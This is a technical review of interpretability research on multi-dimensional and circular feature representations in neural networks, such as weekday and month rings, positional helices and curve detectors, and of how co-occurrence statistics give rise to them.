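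The hypothesis requires the features to be nearly perpendicular, so that no unit vector in one feature's plane has a dot product above some small *δ* with a unit vector in another's. It also requires the features to be statistically independent on the inputs where they are active together, which is a strong condition for real text, where language, subject and style tend to be correlated.

A feature that occupies a plane takes up more room than one that occupies a line. In *d* dimensions, a model can fit at least e^(*Cdδ*²) nearly perpendicular directions, for some constant *C*. If every feature has *k* dimensions, the number that Engels and colleagues could guarantee is much smaller when *d* is large, because its exponent has *k*² in the denominator. They suggest that models will therefore use extra dimensions only for concepts that need them. But their upper limit on the number of features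 hardly falls, and the true number could lie anywhere between the two limits. The pressure to use few dimensions per feature may therefore be much weaker than the lower limit implies.

### Addition and scaling

Olah's reply in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* defines a linear representation by two rules, without specifying a number of dimensions. The first rule, composition as addition, is that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, is that a feature becomes stronger as its vector becomes longer.

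He considers these rules more important than the number of dimensions because so much else in interpretability depends on them. For a weight matrix *W*, addition gives

*W*(*u* + *v*) = *Wu* + *Wv*

so a researcher can study what the weights do to one feature without knowing which others are present. This works just as well when *u* is a point on a circle. If addition failed, researchers would have to rethink how to interpret weights at all.

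A ring can obey both rules. Write the vector for a day at angle *θ* as

*s*(*p* + cos *θ* · *e*₁ + sin *θ* · *e*₂)

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ span the plane of the ring, *p* is a vector at right angles to the plane that all weekdays share, and *s* is the strength. Fixing the day and varying *s* moves the activation along a straight ray from zero. Fixing *s* and varying the day moves it around a ring, which doubles in size when *s* doubles and shrinks to a point as *s* approaches zero. All the rays together form a cone. Without the shared vector *p* the cone would be flat, but strength would still be the distance from zero and the day would still be an angle.

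Engels and colleagues suggest that a cone may be the best description of the circular features they found in GPT-2. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first component was a direction of intensity that corresponded to the circle's radius.

Each ray has a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday", so it acts like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. Olah uses this to explain why linear probes and steering vectors work even if some features have several dimensions. A researcher who chooses one property in advance is looking for one ray. A continuous ring is different because it has infinitely many rays and no obvious reason to treat only a few of them as the real features.

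The addition rule holds between different features, but not between two values on the same ring. On a flat ring of radius 1, Monday plus Thursday is (1, 0) + (−0.901, 0.434) = (0.099, 0.434). The angle of this sum is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, and its length is less than half that of a single day. If each day had its own separate direction, the sum would still show that both days were present. A model that had to represent "Monday and Thursday" at one token would need more than the plain circle.

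Reading a ray's strength is also harder than writing it. Elhage and colleagues had assumed that a neuron can select any linearly represented feature with a weighted sum. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation and this kind of selection as separate properties, and finds that the number of features a model can hold depends on which one is meant. On the circle, for example, a weighted sum aimed at Monday also responds to Tuesday. Olah considered adding a third rule, that a linear function should recover a feature's strength up to some noise, but was not confident that it belonged in the definition. He also suspected that models bend a ring into further dimensions to keep neighbouring values apart. If so, the small principal components that look like noise may be part of the representation.

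In the revised paper, Engels and colleagues cite Olah's reply and concede in a footnote that their features are "linear" in one sense. The new title claims only that some features need more than one dimension. They leave open whether models use any representation in a way that requires it to be non-linear, and they acknowledge that their superposition hypothesis may not be the best description of what models do.

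### Sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a more general form. Each concept has its own manifold, a smooth curve or surface in activation space, and an activation is the sum of one point from each of the few manifolds that are active:

*h* = *m*₁ + *m*₂ + … , with each *m*ᵢ on its manifold *M*ᵢ

If every manifold is a ray, this is the original hypothesis. If one of them is a ring, its point gives the day.

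A concept can take up more dimensions than it varies along. One number, the angle, gives a position on a ring, but the ring takes up at least two dimensions of activation space, and more if it contains higher harmonics. Superposition occurs when the number of dimensions each concept takes up, summed over all concepts, is greater than the number the activation space has.

This model keeps Olah's addition rule but not his scaling rule, so a ring of fixed size that is either present or absent would qualify. Bhalla and colleagues take the linear representation hypothesis to mean one direction per concept and place circles outside it, while under Olah's definition a circle that scales is linear. The disagreement is about the word "linear", since both would write the same sum for a cone of weekdays.

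Bhalla and colleagues assume the formula because it makes proofs possible, and say explicitly that they do not claim networks satisfy it. If the manifolds can have any shape, the formula is also much harder to refute than the original, because a researcher who finds an odd arrangement of activations can nearly always draw some surface through it.

### A code in which length means position

A more serious challenge comes from networks in which a vector's length does not represent strength. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small gated recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. These networks read one token at a time and update a single vector, which has to contain the whole sequence in order after the last symbol.

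The team first expected each position to have its own subspace. To test this, they searched for a rotation that would let them replace the symbol at one position with a symbol from another sequence without changing the others. They then tried subspaces for pairs of adjacent symbols. Both searches failed in the smallest networks, although those networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly.

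A code based on scale worked there. The network stores a symbol as the same vector at every position, multiplied by a different factor for each position. Its gates produce these factors by closing gradually as the sequence goes on. To change symbol A at position 3 to symbol B, the researchers added the vector B − A, multiplied by the factor for position 3.

| Size of the network's vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
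|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences the network repeats correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edits that work, one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Edits that work, one subspace per adjacent pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edits that work, one scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Decimal notation works in a similar way. In 352 = 300 + 50 + 2, the size of each term shows which place its digit belongs to. Multiplying a number by a fixed weight does not, in general, give its middle digit. To find that digit, one has to identify the largest term, subtract it and go on to the next. Csordás and colleagues call representations that work this way "onion representations" because the layers come off one at a time.

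They present the result as a counterexample to the claim that networks represent every feature as a direction. It is less clearly a counterexample to addition, since the vector is still a sum and the edit adds something to it. The result does break the scaling rule, because a longer vector for B means B at a different position, whereas on one of Olah's rays it would mean more B. A circular feature can still follow the scaling rule if each of its rays keeps the same meaning at every length.

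The evidence is also limited to one artificial task. The larger networks had a separate subspace for each position, which suggests that smaller networks use the scale code because they lack room for separate subspaces. However, edits by scale also worked on the larger networks. The result shows that training can produce a scale code, but not yet that large language models use one.

### Knowledge that has no feature

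All of these accounts assume that a model stores what it knows as features in its activations, whether a feature is a ray, a ring or a layer of an onion. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions this in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He accepts the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis but doubts the strong feature hypothesis, which combines the strong form with the claim that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If the strong feature hypothesis were true, a long enough list of directions would completely describe a model, and people could check the model's safety by going through the list.

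Smith's main objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. Suppose we explain how a chess program chooses a legal move by finding a picture of the board inside it. The program still has to choose a move on that inner board, which is nearly the same problem. The explanation must eventually end in machinery that behaves in the right way without consulting another representation. A program that selects a move because of a search 200 moves deep may have no internal variable that records the reason. Similarly, a network could apply the rule for how a knight moves without having a "knights move like this" feature.

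Smith also doubts that a larger dictionary of features is always better. If a model represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features, a dictionary with too many entries may list the nine combinations instead of the six features. His argument removes a reason to be confident in the strong hypothesis, but it doesn't show how far wrong the hypothesis is, because he offers no experiment that measures how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit.

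Replacing directions with planes or manifolds does not answer this objection. A weekday ring represents the days explicitly, and a researcher can locate Tuesday on it. But the rule for getting from Tuesday to Friday may exist only in the weights that act on the ring.

### Which claims a circle refutes

A ring can be a counterexample to the claim that every feature is a single direction with a strength, but only if the model uses the ring as a whole. The ring can also be described as seven directions, one for each day, that happen to lie in one plane. This description is compatible with the claim and reproduces every activation exactly, but it does not explain why Tuesday's direction is next to Monday's. A model that adds days by turning through an angle relies on that arrangement. For a model that only needs to recognise each day's name, the two descriptions would be equally good.

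The weak hypothesis holds in either case, because a model can have rings for weekdays and months alongside thousands of one-dimensional features. Addition also holds, since a ring can be one term in a sum. Scaling has to be tested separately for each ring, for example by checking whether the weekday ring shrinks towards a single point as the evidence for a weekday gets weaker. If the ring stays the same size, it can still be described as part of a sum of manifolds, but it doesn't meet Olah's definition.

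## Circles for days, months and other cycles in trained models

Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use rings as a whole. They first searched the models for rings without choosing the concepts in advance, then overwrote the rings for days and months to see whether the models' answers changed. They presented the results at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

### Searching for rings

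The search starts from the atoms of a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder with enough atoms tends to spread many of them around a ring, so that only a few are active at a time. Two atoms could span the ring's plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every point on the ring, which the training objective penalises. When many atoms are spread around the ring, neighbouring ones point in similar directions, so the ring can be found by grouping similar atoms.

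Engels and colleagues measured the similarity of two atoms by the cosine of the angle between them. In Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 atoms to its two most similar atoms, deleted every link with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. On a flat ring with one atom per day, the cosine is 0.62 for neighbouring days and −0.90 for Monday and Thursday. Monday and Thursday can still end up in the same cluster, because Monday is similar to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Wednesday to Thursday. A threshold above 0.62 would split this idealised week into single days. The real weekday cluster also disappeared when the threshold was too high, and it merged with everything else when the threshold was too low.

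For GPT-2 small, they took about 25,000 atoms from an existing layer 7 autoencoder and sorted them into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise similarities.

For each cluster, they then ran many activations through the autoencoder and set the strength of every atom outside the cluster to zero. This left only the cluster's contribution to each activation. They dropped the activations on which no atom in the cluster was active and plotted the rest along their principal components. On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, this recovered both circles almost exactly.

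The team inspected about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters by eye. In three of them, the points lay in order around a circle: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. The circle of years is surprising because the years of a century do not repeat. In Mistral 7B, the team inspected about 2,000 of some 2,700 clusters and found the days and months again, but nothing else as clear. Mistral's circles also included related words in sensible places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. This suggests that positions between the named points are meaningful, although a model that represented "winter" as a blend of December and January would also put it there.

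Engels and colleagues also scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters with their separability and mixture indices, which estimate whether a cloud of points splits into simpler features. Ranked by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. A different combination of the indices put the months 105th. The team had already picked out the rings by eye, but the ranks show that the indices would have drawn attention to them.

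Eight clusters scored higher than the days-of-the-week cluster, and Engels and colleagues are unsure whether some high-scoring clusters contain features they failed to interpret. They are also unsure why they found so few rings. Most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak to find them, or there may not be many of them.

The clustering method may contribute to the cone shape of these rings, in which the first principal component measures intensity. Each rebuilt point is a sum of the cluster's atoms with non-negative strengths, so multiplying all the strengths by the same positive number gives another point that the autoencoder could produce. Finding out whether the ring grows and shrinks in the model itself would require measuring the original activations.

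### Day and month arithmetic

To test whether models use the rings, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts in which the position of a day or month matters, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days gave 49 prompts, and twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months gave 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had a higher score than all the other days or months.

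| | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has well-ordered rings for both days and months, but it does no better than guessing when it has to add days or months. The two larger models can do these sums, but they also do no better than guessing when the sums are written as bare arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

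Engels and colleagues list all of the models' errors. Mistral 7B answered 26 of the 28 weekday prompts correctly for durations of one to four days, but only 5 of the 21 for longer durations. It got all seven prompts with "seven days" wrong, although the answer is the starting day. Of its wrong answers, 13 of the 18 weekdays and 17 of the 19 months came immediately before the right answer. Turning slightly too little around a circle would cause such errors, but so would counting the starting day as day one. Of Llama 3 8B's 20 wrong weekdays, 18 were Tuesday or Thursday, which looks more like a bias toward certain answers than a failure to count far enough.

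### Overwriting the day with two numbers

In both larger models, the activation vectors at the day's token formed a ring in the top two principal components at many layers, but not all. The duration comes before the day in the prompt, so these vectors also contain information about the duration, which appears in some plots as a spread along a line.

To find the plane of the ring at a given layer, the team fitted a circular probe. Let *h* be the activation vector at the day's token, *W* the matrix that extracts its top five principal components, and *c*(*d*) the cosine and sine of day *d*'s angle on the plain circle. The probe is the matrix *P*, with two rows and five columns, that makes the following sum as small as possible over all the prompts:

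Σ ‖*PWh* − *c*(*d*)‖²

A good fit to a circle is weak evidence by itself, and the interventions are a stronger test. Seven days vary along at most six dimensions, so a probe that combines five components could fit a circle fairly well even if the model represented the days in a scrambled order.

Suppose the prompt asks for two days from Monday and the team wants the model to continue as if it had read "Friday". They replace *h* with

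*h*\* = *h̄* + *W*ᵀ*P*⁺(*c*(Friday) − *PWh̄*)

where *h̄* is the average activation over all the prompts and *P*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *P*, which finds the smallest change in the five components that the probe registers as the desired change on the circle. (The formula printed in the paper omits the *PW* before the average, but the dimensions do not match without it.) The new vector equals the average everywhere except in the plane of the ring, where it sits at Friday's ideal position, (−0.901, −0.434). If the model uses that plane, "Sunday" should now score higher than "Wednesday".

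The researchers compute the position from the day's number and take nothing in the new vector from a run on a prompt containing "Friday". All the information about the day at that token is therefore in two numbers, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. They set the rest of the vector to its average because the model may also store the original day there, and a copy of "Monday" could compete with the inserted "Friday".

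At each layer, they repeated this for every prompt and every other possible starting point, for a total of 49 × 6 = 294 interventions for weekdays and 144 × 11 = 1,584 for months. They measured the effect as the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a more negative number means a more successful intervention. For comparison, they replaced the whole vector with one from a run that used the other day, replaced only its top five principal components, or replaced the whole vector with the average.

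In the early layers of both models, overwriting the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole vector. This is evidence against the days being represented by seven separate directions of equal strength. With seven such directions, any one plane would hold only a third of the variance among the days. If later layers used weighted sums to read the day, an edit in that plane would on average have only a third of the effect of a full replacement.

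The circle edit also usually worked better than replacing the five principal components, even though those components include the plane. The comparison is uneven, though, because the five-component edit kept the rest of the original vector and the circle edit did not.

The effect fades around layers 15 to 17. By then attention has copied the day to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and changing the original no longer alters the copy.

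The experiment shows that a position in the plane is enough for later layers to compute the day. It does not show that the plane is necessary, because the team did not erase the plane while leaving everything else intact. The models may normally also use information about the day from outside the plane.

### Between the days

The seven inserted points all lie on the circle, so they cannot show how points elsewhere in the plane affect the model's answer. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues inserted points at 100 angles and at distances from the centre between 0 and twice the normal radius, and recorded which day became the model's top answer. They repeated this for durations of two, three, four and five days, and concluded from the resulting maps that the angle encodes the day.

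This shows that the model responds sensibly to points it would rarely or never produce itself, but it does not prove that the model treats the angle as a continuous quantity. Later layers could instead have seven detectors, one for each day, that each compute a weighted sum of the two coordinates. The detector with the largest sum would determine the answer. This would also divide the plane into seven wedges that meet at the centre, so distance from the centre would not affect the answer.

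### Two ways to find the same plane

The team fitted the circular probe to the same task on which they tested it, which is a weakness. The clustering method offers a check, because the autoencoder learned its atoms from more than a billion tokens of general text. When the team projected Mistral's layer-8 activations on the weekday prompts into the plane of the weekday cluster, the days again formed a circle. They then repeated the interventions with a circular probe fitted within that plane. The weekday labels still set each day's position on the circle, but the plane came from the autoencoder.

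| Source of the plane | Intervention at layer 8 | Same probe used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to the prompts at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| Weekday cluster of the layer-8 autoencoder | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.58 means that the new answer was typically about 13 times as likely as the original, and −2.01 means about 7 times, so the fitted probe was somewhat better at layer 8. Two layers earlier, the probe had no useful effect, while the autoencoder's plane still worked. The probe's value near zero is roughly what we would expect if the edit had erased the original day without putting in a new one. Apparently, the probe had picked up details specific to layer 8, while the autoencoder had found a plane that persists from layer to layer. Engels and colleagues call this "intriguing evidence" that the autoencoder's feature is more robust, but the comparison covers only one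 model, one task and the few layers around layer 8.

### From the starting day to the answer

The interventions test how changing an input to the calculation affects the result, so they do not show how the model adds the duration to the day. Engels and colleagues traced the calculation by patching the output of each attention block and MLP in turn. MLPs first process the day and duration tokens, a few attention heads copy the results to the last token, and more MLPs at that token compute the answer in around layers 20 to 25.

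At the last token, the top principal components do not show an obvious circle for the answer, because the starting day and the duration account for much of the variation there. To remove their effect, the team predicted each activation vector from 14 indicators, one for each starting day and each duration, and subtracted the prediction. In layer 25 of Mistral 7B, what remained formed a clear ring in the order of the answers.

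The model starts with a day on one ring and ends with a day on another. Engels and colleagues suggest that the MLPs do this by combining angles, by analogy with small networks trained on modular addition. The two rings are consistent with that, but an MLP that had memorised the answers to all 49 prompts could also write them onto a ring. *Neural Geometry* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes later work on this step in Llama 3.1 8B, which found a general addition module that operates on circular representations of numbers.

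### The helix of positions in GPT-2

Researchers found circular structure in how GPT-2 represents word order before they looked for it in weekdays. GPT-2 has a table of 1,024 learned vectors, one for each input position, and adds the matching vector to each token's embedding. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, plotted these vectors on their first three principal components, which account for about 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small, and found that they form a helix.

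A helix is a circle with a drift along a third direction. An ideal one would put position *t* at

(cos *ωt*, sin *ωt*, *bt*)

where *ω* is the angle between one position and the next and *b* is the drift per step. Seen along its axis, this is a circle, but unlike days, positions never repeat, and the third coordinate distinguishes positions that share an angle. The step to the next position is always the same operation, a turn by *ω* and a shift by *b*. In the discussion of the post, one reader suggested that this would make it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens from anywhere in the text.

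Yedidia compared nine versions of GPT-2, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and found a clear helix in all but GPT-2 XL. In the OpenAI models, the first 100 or so positions depart from the helix; they are more spread out and seem to use different dimensions.

A straight line would also make every step the same, so the regularity of the steps does not explain the curve. Another reader proposed that the vectors must stay close to the origin but far enough apart to distinguish, which forces a long line to curl up. The rescaling of activations inside a transformer would also favour this, because it removes differences in length. Gibson (2025) later found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens, which fits the proposal. Neither the helix nor these lengths show that the model finds earlier tokens by rotation, and Yedidia left open why the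 vectors form a helix.

The finding applies to an older kind of model, as Gibson notes that modern models do not add position vectors. Engels and colleagues also distinguish the helix from their own rings because the helix lies in a separate table of parameters, whereas a weekday ring represents a concept the model has to extract from the text.

### Orientation in image models

A curve's orientation in an image is also cyclic, since the curve looks the same after a full turn. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves. Each neuron has a preferred orientation. As a curve turns away from that orientation, the neuron's response falls, reaching about zero at 45 degrees, while the response of the neuron with the next orientation rises.

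The team tested this with photographs and with artificial curves whose orientation, radius and colour they could set. The artificial curves produced responses of up to 24 standard deviations above a neuron's average. Changes in colour or brightness had little effect, but some barely visible changes in orientation or curvature altered a response by several standard deviations. In a follow-up paper, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built curve detectors by hand from what they had learned about the network's weights. The hand-built neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of orientations and radii.

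The ten neurons left two wide gaps in the orientations they covered. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of the layer where most of the curve detectors lie. Some of its atoms matched the known neurons, and others responded to the orientations in the gaps, which the network had represented with combinations of neurons. One neuron responded to two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it mainly into one atom for each orientation and a third for both. The third atom became weaker when Gorton raised the penalty on active atoms, which suggests that it was partly a product of the method.

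These detectors are more like the smooth, overlapping bumps that scikit-learn offers for encoding the hour than like a sine and cosine pair. They still imply a closed loop in activation space, because if we turn a curve through 360 degrees, the responses change gradually and return to their starting values. The loop cannot be a flat circle, because each neuron's bump is about 90 degrees wide, which requires higher harmonics. This is an inference from individual neurons and atoms, since the published plots show each detector's response at each orientation but not the shape that all the responses form together.

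Image models may also represent hue as a circle, since it runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* cites several studies in which such models represent colours on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. Smoothness alone does not establish that the hues form a ring, because a smooth surface could end at some hue instead of joining up.

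### A sphere of stars

A position in the sky is given by two numbers, right ascension and declination, which correspond to longitude and latitude. Right ascension is cyclic, running from 0 to 360 degrees and starting again. A flat map of the two therefore places neighboring points at opposite edges, just as a line of weekdays places Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. A sphere in three dimensions avoids this problem.

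Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a spherical representation of the sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They inserted the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and took the activations at the last token. They then fitted a linear map from the top eight principal components to the objects' positions on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time and using the map to predict its position.

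In six of the models, the best layers explained 65 to 85% of the variance in position, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses on a sphere would typically be off by 90 degrees, and a constellation has a typical radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the predictions were usually close to the correct position. The map was harder to recover from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and harder still when the prompts followed the format used to train it.

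To rule out a flat map, Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested which coordinates best explain the distances between the objects' activation vectors. Declination is almost the same as one of the sphere's three coordinates, so they set both aside. The sphere's other two coordinates still explained the distances well, while right ascension as a plain number had a weight of zero or less. The distances therefore lacked the jump that a flat map would require.

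Distance from the sphere's centre mainly separated constellations, which lay further out, from individual stars. It did not reliably reflect how far away a star is.

The sphere also depends strongly on the question. With general prompts, such as "X was named after", it disappeared almost completely from the top eight components. It is also much less precise than the models' knowledge. When models capable of reasoning were allowed to reason about coordinates, they placed most stars and other single objects within one degree of their true positions. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not overwrite a star's position on the sphere, so it remains unknown whether the models use the sphere even to answer the questions about neighbours that make it appear.

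## How language statistics produce circles

GPT-2 arranges the days and months in rings, but it does no better than guessing when it has to add days or months, so the rings need an explanation other than calendar arithmetic. A likely source is the training text, where "January" appears near "February" more often than near "August". Training can turn such differences into distances between vectors.

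### From word counts to word vectors

Karkada and colleagues worked out this explanation for word vectors, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words *i* and *j* close together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ the frequencies of the two words. If words fell independently, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence measures the departure from this:

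*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

It is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts and 1 for a pair that occurs together three times that often.

Word2vec, a standard method for training word vectors, approximately fits the vectors so that their dot products match these values, giving *w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ ≈ *M*ᵢⱼ. Because the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, they can capture only the strongest patterns in the matrix *M*. These patterns are eigenvectors of *M*, which are lists of numbers, here one per word, that multiplying by *M* only rescales. The scaling factor is called the eigenvalue. Each dimension of the word vectors holds one eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

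The theory's main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. March and May are then as strongly associated as November and January. In the months' part of the matrix, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant. The months' part is also symmetric, because January and March have the same value as March and January. Sines and cosines are eigenvectors of every matrix that is both circulant and symmetric.

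### A seven-day example

Suppose the normalised co-occurrence of two weekdays is 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for days one apart, 0.25 for days two apart and 0.125 for days three apart. The first three rows of the matrix are then

```
             Mon    Tue    Wed    Thu    Fri    Sat    Sun
Monday       1      0.5    0.25   0.125  0.125  0.25   0.5
Tuesday      0.5    1      0.5    0.25   0.125  0.125  0.25
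Wednesday    0.25   0.5    1      0.5    0.25   0.125  0.125
```

Now multiply the matrix by the cosines of the days' angles on the plain circle. Monday's row gives

1 + 0.5 × (0.623 + 0.623) + 0.25 × (−0.223 − 0.223) + 0.125 × (−0.901 − 0.901) = 1.29

which is 1.29 times Monday's cosine of 1. Tuesday's row gives 0.80, which is 1.29 times Tuesday's cosine of 0.623, and the other rows work the same way. The reason is that each day has one partner *m* days ahead and one *m* days behind, with equal weights, and

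cos(*θ* + *φ*) + cos(*θ* − *φ*) = 2 cos *φ* cos *θ*

The two partners together contribute a fixed multiple of the day's own cosine. The same holds for the sines and for the higher harmonics. The eigenvalue of harmonic *k* is

*λ*ₖ = 1 + cos(360°·*k*/7) + 0.5 cos(360°·2*k*/7) + 0.25 cos(360°·3*k*/7)

The cosine and sine of each harmonic share this eigenvalue. The seventh eigenvector has the same value for every day, so it disappears when PCA subtracts the average.

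The table compares these eigenvalues with those for a flat pattern, in which every pair of different days has a co-occurrence of 0.25.

| Harmonic | Eigenvalue, falling co-occurrence | Share of variance | Eigenvalue, flat co-occurrence | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.29 | 60.6% | 0.75 | 33.3% |
| Second | 0.48 | 22.7% | 0.75 | 33.3% |
| Third | 0.36 | 16.7% | 0.75 | 33.3% |

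When co-occurrence falls with the distance between days, the first two principal components are the cosine and sine of the first harmonic, and plotting them puts the days on a perfect circle in calendar order. The plot leaves out the other 39% of the variance. Thursday is 2.2 times as far from Monday as Tuesday is in the plot, but only 1.3 times as far in the full space.

If every pair of weekdays occurred together equally often, all seven days would be equally far apart. Many planes would then fit the data equally well, and small accidents in the data would determine which one PCA returned. For a circle to appear, weekdays must not only occur together often, but do so more often when they are close in the week than when they are far apart.

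How co-occurrence declines with distance also affects the order of the days in the plot. If each day had a co-occurrence of 0.5 with the days two away and 0 with all others, the third harmonic would have the largest eigenvalue. The plot would still show an evenly spaced ring, but the days would follow the third harmonic's order, with Monday between Wednesday and Saturday.

### Months in Wikipedia and in Gemma

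To see whether real text has this symmetry, Karkada and colleagues took 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles and counted how often the 25,000 most common words occurred within 16 words of each other. The part of the matrix covering the months was close to circulant, and the association between two months fell roughly exponentially as the interval between them grew.

The diagonal entries, which pair each month with itself, did not fit the exponential curve. This should not affect the order of the harmonics, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all eigenvalues equally. But it does change each harmonic's share of the variance. In the weekday example, raising the diagonal from 1 to 2 would cut the first harmonic's share from 61% to 45%.

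An exponential decline also determines how strong each harmonic is. For a cycle with many points, the strength of harmonic *n* is proportional to

1 / √(1 + (*πσn*)²)

where *σ* measures how slowly the association falls, in units of half a cycle. When it falls slowly, the strengths approach 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The second harmonic bends the months' loop into a saddle.

The team computed word vectors from the Wikipedia matrix and compared them with these predictions. The months formed the predicted loop, and so did the 365 dates of the year, which the team had turned into single words such as "January 1". The theory was about right on the relative sizes of the harmonics but usually wrong on their absolute sizes. The team attributes this error to negative eigenvalues in the real matrix, which the simple version of the theory leaves out.

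May did not fit the ring of months. The word "may" also expresses possibility, so it appears near different words than the other months do, and Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when finding the plane of the ring. Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, shows the same distortion through all its layers when it reads "May" on its own. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer and the ring becomes rounder. Co-occurrence counts alone do not explain this correction, because it depends on the model's use of context, and the team lists it as something their theory doesn't cover.

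The rest of Gemma's ring looks much like the prediction from word counts. This resemblance is weaker evidence than the results for word vectors, where a theorem links counts to geometry. A language model learns from much more than pairs of words, and the team did not retrain one on altered text to see whether its ring changed.

The tests also used months rather than days of the week. Days of the week may be less symmetric, since text about weekends probably pairs "Saturday" with "Sunday" more often than "Sunday" with "Monday". The eigenvectors would then not be exact sines and cosines, but if the asymmetry were moderate, the days would still form a distorted ring.

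### The circle without the months' own counts

If the ring came only from months appearing next to each other, it should disappear when that pattern is removed. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the normalised co-occurrence of every pair of months to zero, the value it would have if months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts. They changed the co-occurrence matrix directly instead of deleting sentences, so each month's associations with words other than months did not change. They then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions.

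The ring remained, with the months in the right order (again leaving out May). The dot products between the months' vectors were also close to the co-occurrence values that the team had erased.

The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". December and January are associated with many of the same words, so their vectors end up close together even if the two months never appear side by side. The team confirmed this with a vocabulary of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the months' own co-occurrences set to zero. The months formed a ring in the right order. When the team replaced the seasonal words with the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, the months lost their order.

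The team's explanation is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences which words appear. Here it is the time of year, *t*. Each word *i* has a season *t*ᵢ in which it is most common:

*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) (1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

where *g* is highest at zero, falls off on both sides and averages to zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, then averaging over the year gives

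*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*) *P*(*j*) (1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ))

where *K* depends only on the interval between the two words' seasons. Translation symmetry is now a result instead of an assumption, and it applies to every seasonal word.

This also explains why the circle survives when the months' co-occurrences with one another are erased. With *N* seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the eigenvalues of the strongest harmonics grow in proportion to *N*. The erasure sets only 12 × 12 = 144 entries to zero, however large *N* is, so when *N* is large the change is too small to disturb the main eigenvectors. The vectors must also have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so that training keeps the broad seasonal pattern and captures little of the effect of the zeros.

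The model simplifies real words, many of which are not tied to a season and most of which carry other meanings. An extended version adds independent two-valued attributes, such as singular or plural, and the circle still appears in its own dimensions. It is less clear that the argument applies to weekdays, because fewer words seem to be tied to one day of the week than to one time of the year.

### Years and other open sequences

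Years also have a natural order, but 1999 is not next to 1900. Karkada and colleagues solved this case separately. If the association between two years falls exponentially with the gap between them, the principal components are again waves, but these waves do not complete a whole number of cycles between the first year and the last. The years therefore form an open loop in the first two components, and the faster waves in later components add ripples.

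The word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars, because the war years break the symmetry by having so many Wikipedia articles about them. In Gemma, which reads a year digit by digit, years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, also had similar activations.

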